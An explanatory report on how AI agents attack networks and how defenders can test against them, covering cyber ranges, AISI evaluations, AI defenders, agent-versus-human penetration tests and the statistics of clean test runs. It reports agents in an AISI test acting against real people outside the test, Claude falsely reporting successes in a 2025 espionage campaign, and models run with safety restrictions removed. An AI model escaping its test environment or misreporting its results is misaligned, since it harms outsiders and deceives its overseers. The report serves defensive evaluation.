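Cutting off attackers' income may work better than cutting off their tools. Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and selected operators of critical infrastructure. A single hospital that refuses to pay gains little protection if criminals can't predict its refusal. But if they know that no hospital can pay, they have less reason to attack any of them. The ban would do nothing against spies, however, and ransomware gangs could turn to private companies that can still pay.

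### The case for basic protections first

Many officials and practitioners think that ordinary precautions, applied everywhere, would prevent more harm than new national systems. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* lists five: putting fewer systems on the internet, patching faster, dealing with old technology, controlling who can log in, and rehearsing the response to an attack. Dan Jarvis, the British security minister, argues in the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) that "greater guardrails on AI alone" will not fix long-standing vulnerabilities. Michael Jepson, who leads a team of testers at the security firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that the organisations attackers breach are mostly "failing to get the basics right".

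The intrusions of 2026 mostly support this view, since agents repeatedly relied on old flaws, excessive permissions and stolen passwords. But basic protections would not have stopped an attacker who learned of the PHP flaws before the patch came out. Jepson was also responding to the July proposal for Cyber Shield, before the autumn ARTEX campaigns. SecurityWeek reported that, at about that time, the NCSC had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" across a complete real-world intrusion.

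Which approach prevents more break-ins depends on how many organisations adopt the basics. In the earlier example, 1,000 organisations suffer ten break-ins a week between them. A national system that cuts the risk at the 100 most important ones by 90% would prevent 0.9 break-ins a week, while basic precautions that halve the risk at 600 organisations would prevent three. The national system would be the better choice if a break-in at an important organisation did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as one elsewhere, which is plausible for a power company.

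The basic precautions prevent only 0.2 break-ins a week if 4% of organisations take them, which is roughly the share of the FTSE 350 that signed the pledge at its launch. They therefore need wider adoption, which advice has done little to achieve. The December plan offers small firms a discount on Cyber Essentials certificates, according to The News International's *UK bets £2.5 billion on a major offensive cyber warfare push* (2026), and requires public-sector suppliers to have the certificate or equivalent protections. For most other businesses the precautions remain voluntary. Ministers say they will intervene further if too few organisations act, but they have not said how they will decide.

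## Testing a defence against AI attackers

An organisation that has taken every basic precaution still does not know whether those precautions would stop a capable AI agent. It can test this by having agents attack its network, or a copy of it, and recording how far they get. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much harder to interpret, especially for a defender who expects thousands of attempts.

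### Setting up a test

Testers usually work in a cyber range, where a successful attack harms nobody. They build a network and decide what access the agent starts with, which might be a stolen employee account or only a connection to the outside of the network. They give the agent a goal they can check, such as retrieving a particular password. They also set a limit, often in tokens, and a run ends when the agent reaches the goal or the limit. The agent makes different choices each time, so testers repeat the run from the same starting point. They also decide whether anyone defends the network. In many ranges nobody does, so the agent can set off alarms without consequence.

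A range must also keep the agents from escaping. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people outside the test. AISI had given them internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor runs live and reconsidered its test designs. Restricting internet access makes a test safer, but it may lead testers to underestimate real attackers, who can look up a tool or a published flaw whenever they like.

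### From a weak network to a hardened one

One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026, when the strongest models had ten runs each and up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and took over the whole network in three of its ten runs, which no model had done before. Success was still rising as token use reached the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more takeovers.

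The network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The test also did not penalise the models for actions that would have raised an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and that the test could not show how well it would do against well-defended ones.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The observed success rate doubled, but ten runs are so few that, if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead in about one comparison in eight. A second range, focused on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before, and the newer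 version did so in three of ten runs, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

In a long attack, a small gain in skill at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had to succeed at each one, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the expected number of takeovers from three in ten runs to six in ten.

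AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate directories for its offices, administrators and research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not plant an attack route for the models to find. The agents started with network access but no directory account, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research directory's main administrator.

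Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

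Several features made Zero Energy easier to attack than its designers intended or than a well-run network would be. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Credential Guard, a Windows protection that Marcus Hutchins recommends, was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public.

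On the other hand, AISI gave the models no human help, and Zorz notes that human guidance, a bigger budget or better supporting software could each have improved their results. The test network was also small and tidy. Most real companies have old accounts and forgotten servers, which give an intruder more to exploit, though they also use cloud services that the test network did not include.

### Adding a defender

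Zero Energy had automatic security software on its machines but no human or AI to respond to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team as quick as the water utility's would have had ample time to remove the agent if it had set off an alarm well before the end and someone had noticed.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put an AI defender in the same network as the AI attacker. The defender could tighten settings, watch for intruders and act against them during the attack. The table compares attacks with and without a defender. In the first two networks, the attacker had to find pieces of hidden text, and the defender used whichever of its strategies worked best.

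| Network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test network of 6 machines | Found all the hidden text | Found none |
| Test network of 30 machines | Found all the hidden text | Found none |
| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company exercise | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45% fewer, at a third of the speed |

This is encouraging, but runs on the two test networks lasted only an hour, and an attacker that fails in that time may succeed if given a week. The paper also predates GPT-6 Astra. Several of its researchers work for companies that sell AI security tools or cyber ranges, and one of the defending models, alias2-mini, is their own.

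That small model was nearly useless as an attacker, yet on the test networks it defended as well as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. In the company exercise it spotted the intruder ten times faster than Opus did, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The small model would have ranked above Opus if the test had recorded only the time to detection, even though Opus was the better defender in that exercise.

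Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried three ways of organising the attackers: a single agent working alone, a lead agent that started helpers which worked separately, and a lead agent and helpers that shared a communication channel. For the military and company exercises with a defender, they chose the shared channel because it let the agents coordinate across different parts of a network.

### Agents against human testers

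Ranges leave out much of the mess of a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead tested on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws and asked them to work for at least ten hours. Each agent started from the same kind of machine as the professionals, and only its first ten hours counted.

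The researchers had built their own system, ARTEMIS (different from ARTEX), in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. They scored each valid flaw on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Tester | Valid flaws | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
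| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler system, with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would have come second on seriousness alone and third on difficulty alone, so its high rank does not depend much on how the researchers combined the two. But each version had only one trial, and a second might have changed the order. The agents also reported more flaws that turned out to be false than the professionals did, and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and screen.

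GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, but did about equally well in both on capture-the-flag puzzles. A group of agents with a supervisor therefore seems to help most on large networks, where an attacker has to track many leads for hours. ARTEMIS never ran more than eight agents at once. None of these tests set hundreds of agents against one defended network, so the best evidence about groups of that size still comes from the real break-ins of 2026.

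The professionals found 49 flaws between them. Most of the professionals found the same two, but almost every other flaw was found by only one or two people. The best individual found 13, about a quarter of the total. An organisation that hires one tester, human or AI, should therefore expect to miss most of what a varied group would find.

The trial also did not measure whether anyone would have stopped the testers. A member of the university's IT staff watched the network, but only to catch accidents. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how today's agents compare with professionals.

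### What easy and hard targets cost

In November 2026 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre published a test of ARTEX on two isolated machines. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that the agency connected the tool to a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 without its safety restrictions. One target was a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program that companies use to store their source code. The other was a training website with deliberate flaws. The costs below, like those for Zero Energy, cover only the use of the AI model.

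| Target | Attacker | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training website | ARTEX with GLM 5.3 | About 1 minute | Under €0.20 |
| Outdated GitLab server | ARTEX with GLM 5.3 | About 35 minutes | About €2 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours (median) | $168 (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours (median) | $429 (median) |

ARTEX had difficulty identifying the GitLab version, and the 35 minutes do not include the time this took. This difficulty supports the FBI's advice to stop servers from displaying their version numbers. The Dutch agency calls its set-up simple because the agency tested one release of the tool and one model. It also says that existing security measures remain effective and that attackers have had mixed results with such tools.

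Taking over the hardened network cost very roughly 70 times as much as taking over the outdated server. Some of that gap comes from the different models and goals, since taking over one server is a much smaller goal than taking over a whole research network. But even $168 buys less than three hours of a professional tester's time at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give. Strong settings therefore did little to make Zero Energy unprofitable to attack, and helped more by excluding weaker attackers, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, and by giving a defender hours instead of minutes to respond.

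An attacker with many agents can also finish faster than the median run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50 and took a third of the median time. Someone who started 12 copies at once and stopped the rest when the first got in might have finished in a little over five hours for about $600. On a monitored network, though, running 12 copies would also have been more likely to raise an alarm.

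Prices also differ widely between models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports what AISI paid for one run of 100 million tokens in a range:

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | About 120 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | About 220 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | About 8,400 |

If a tester spends a fixed budget on 8,400 cheap runs of a model that cannot get past the first barrier, the last 8,000 will add almost nothing to what the first few hundred showed.

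### What clean runs can prove

Suppose agents attack a network in 30 test runs and fail every time. If the chance of a breach is q per run, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − q)^30, which falls to 5% when q is about 9.5%. The defender can therefore be 95% confident only that the chance of a breach is below about 10% per run. After n runs without a breach, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

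That is a weak guarantee, because if the true chance were 9.5%, another 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one breach. A small number of runs is much more useful for exposing a weak defence than for confirming a strong one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs against Zero Energy, which shows, with the same confidence, that its success rate there is at least 78%. If all 12 runs had failed, the success rate could still have been as high as 22%.

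Suppose a defender expects 100,000 independent campaigns, as in Lohn's example, and wants the total risk of a breach to stay below 5%. Each campaign must then have no more than about a 5 in 10 million chance of causing a breach. By the rule of three, the defender would need nearly 6 million test runs without a breach to show this. The table gives the cost at $168 a run.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible risk per run | Risk from 100,000 campaigns at that rate | Cost of the test |
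|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | $500,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 63% | $50 million |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 4.9% | $1 billion |

In general, the defender needs about 58 clean runs for every real campaign it expects. Time is an obstacle as well as money. At 15.4 hours a run, 6 million runs would keep 1,000 copies of the range busy for more than ten years, and by then the network and the attackers would have changed.

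The calculation also assumes that the network stays the same during the test. If run 2,000 exposes a flaw and the defender repairs it, the earlier runs tested a different network, so strictly speaking the count starts again. The repair usually makes the network safer, but it can also introduce a new flaw.

More seriously, clean runs are evidence only about attackers like the ones tested, and no statistical formula can correct for an attacker that the tester did not try. Someone who had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol could have recorded any number of clean runs, and GPT-6 Astra would still have broken in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in real software, some of them in widely used programs and mobile systems.

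### Testing one layer at a time

A defender can establish much smaller breach probabilities by testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates. Suppose a network has eight layers that fail independently. To keep the chance of a breach below 5 in 10 million, each layer can let through up to about 16% of attempts. Twenty-nine runs against each layer, with no attack getting through, would show this for all eight at once with 95% confidence. These 232 runs would cost about $39,000 at Zero Energy prices, compared with $1 billion for testing the network as a whole. If a layer sometimes fails, the tester needs more runs to measure how often, but probably hundreds rather than millions.

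To test the fifth layer, the tester starts the agent behind the first four and gives it whatever a real intruder would have collected on the way, such as stolen passwords and a map of the network. An agent without them will make the layer look stronger than it is.

The tester also needs to check reliably whether the agent got through, because agents sometimes report successes that did not happen, as Claude did in the espionage campaign of 2025. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which measures how agents move between machines in a Windows network, uses a second language model as a judge. The judge counts a task as successful only when a set condition shows that it worked. A fixed check, such as whether a particular file has appeared, would avoid the risk that the judge is also wrong.

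The saving comes entirely from multiplying the results for each layer, and the product is wrong if one cause can defeat several layers or if agents share what they have broken. The method also requires a complete list of the routes an attacker could take. In Zero Energy, the models used a misconfigured router to bypass machines they were supposed to break into first. Each planned layer could have passed a separate test without revealing this route.

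Averaging over different attackers can also make the tester underestimate how often attacks succeed. Suppose half of all attackers are weak and get through each layer 1% of the time, and the other half are strong and get through 60% of the time. The average is 30.5%, which over eight layers gives about one success in 13,000 attempts. But the strong attackers succeed about once in 60 attempts, so the true overall rate is about one in 120, more than 100 times higher. The tester should therefore use the strongest available attacker at every layer.

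Because of these problems, a defender is better off doing both kinds of test. Even a few dozen runs through the whole network can reveal unexpected routes, and runs against single layers can measure how strong each layer is.

### What a test report should state

A claim that a network "withstood AI attack" means little unless the reader knows the test conditions. The table shows what a credible report might contain for an imaginary company that wants to protect its customer database.

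| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget | 100 million tokens per run, with agents still making progress at the limit in four runs |
| Runs | 32 started, 30 finished, no breach; the risk per run could still be as high as 9.5% |
| Access given | One ordinary employee's account, a list of software versions, no internet |
| Defenders | Automatic isolation at all times, two analysts on weekdays, nobody at night |
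| Strongest attacker | GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, in groups of up to eight agents with a shared channel |
| Next test | In three months, or sooner after a major change to the network or the release of a stronger model |

Four of the runs were still making progress when they ended, so an attacker with a larger budget might have succeeded. Leaving out the two unfinished runs is reasonable if they stopped because the range crashed, but if staff stopped them because the agents were getting too close to succeeding, leaving them out biases the result in the defence's favour.

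The report should also give the defenders' working hours. In one of the real ARTEX intrusions, at a Dutch volunteer group, monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in, but according to YAC News nobody looked at it for more than seven hours. A test held on a weekday morning, with staff who know it is coming, would not have shown this delay.

A description of an AI attacker needs to cover more than the model's name. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testers should assess the whole system, which includes the model, the software that runs it, its tools and how freely it can act. Lin and colleagues' results support this, since the same GPT-5 model beat half of the professionals when run in one system and none when run in another.

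Test results also go out of date quickly. Booz Allen added revised rankings to its report after testing newer models. The lag between closed and open-weight models may suggest roughly how often to repeat a test. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. The Decoder puts the gap at about seven months on the 32-step network. If those gaps persist, a defender who tests against the best closed model has perhaps four to seven months before criminals can run something similar on their own computers. Attackers who steal access to the closed model or get round its safeguards will not have to wait that long.
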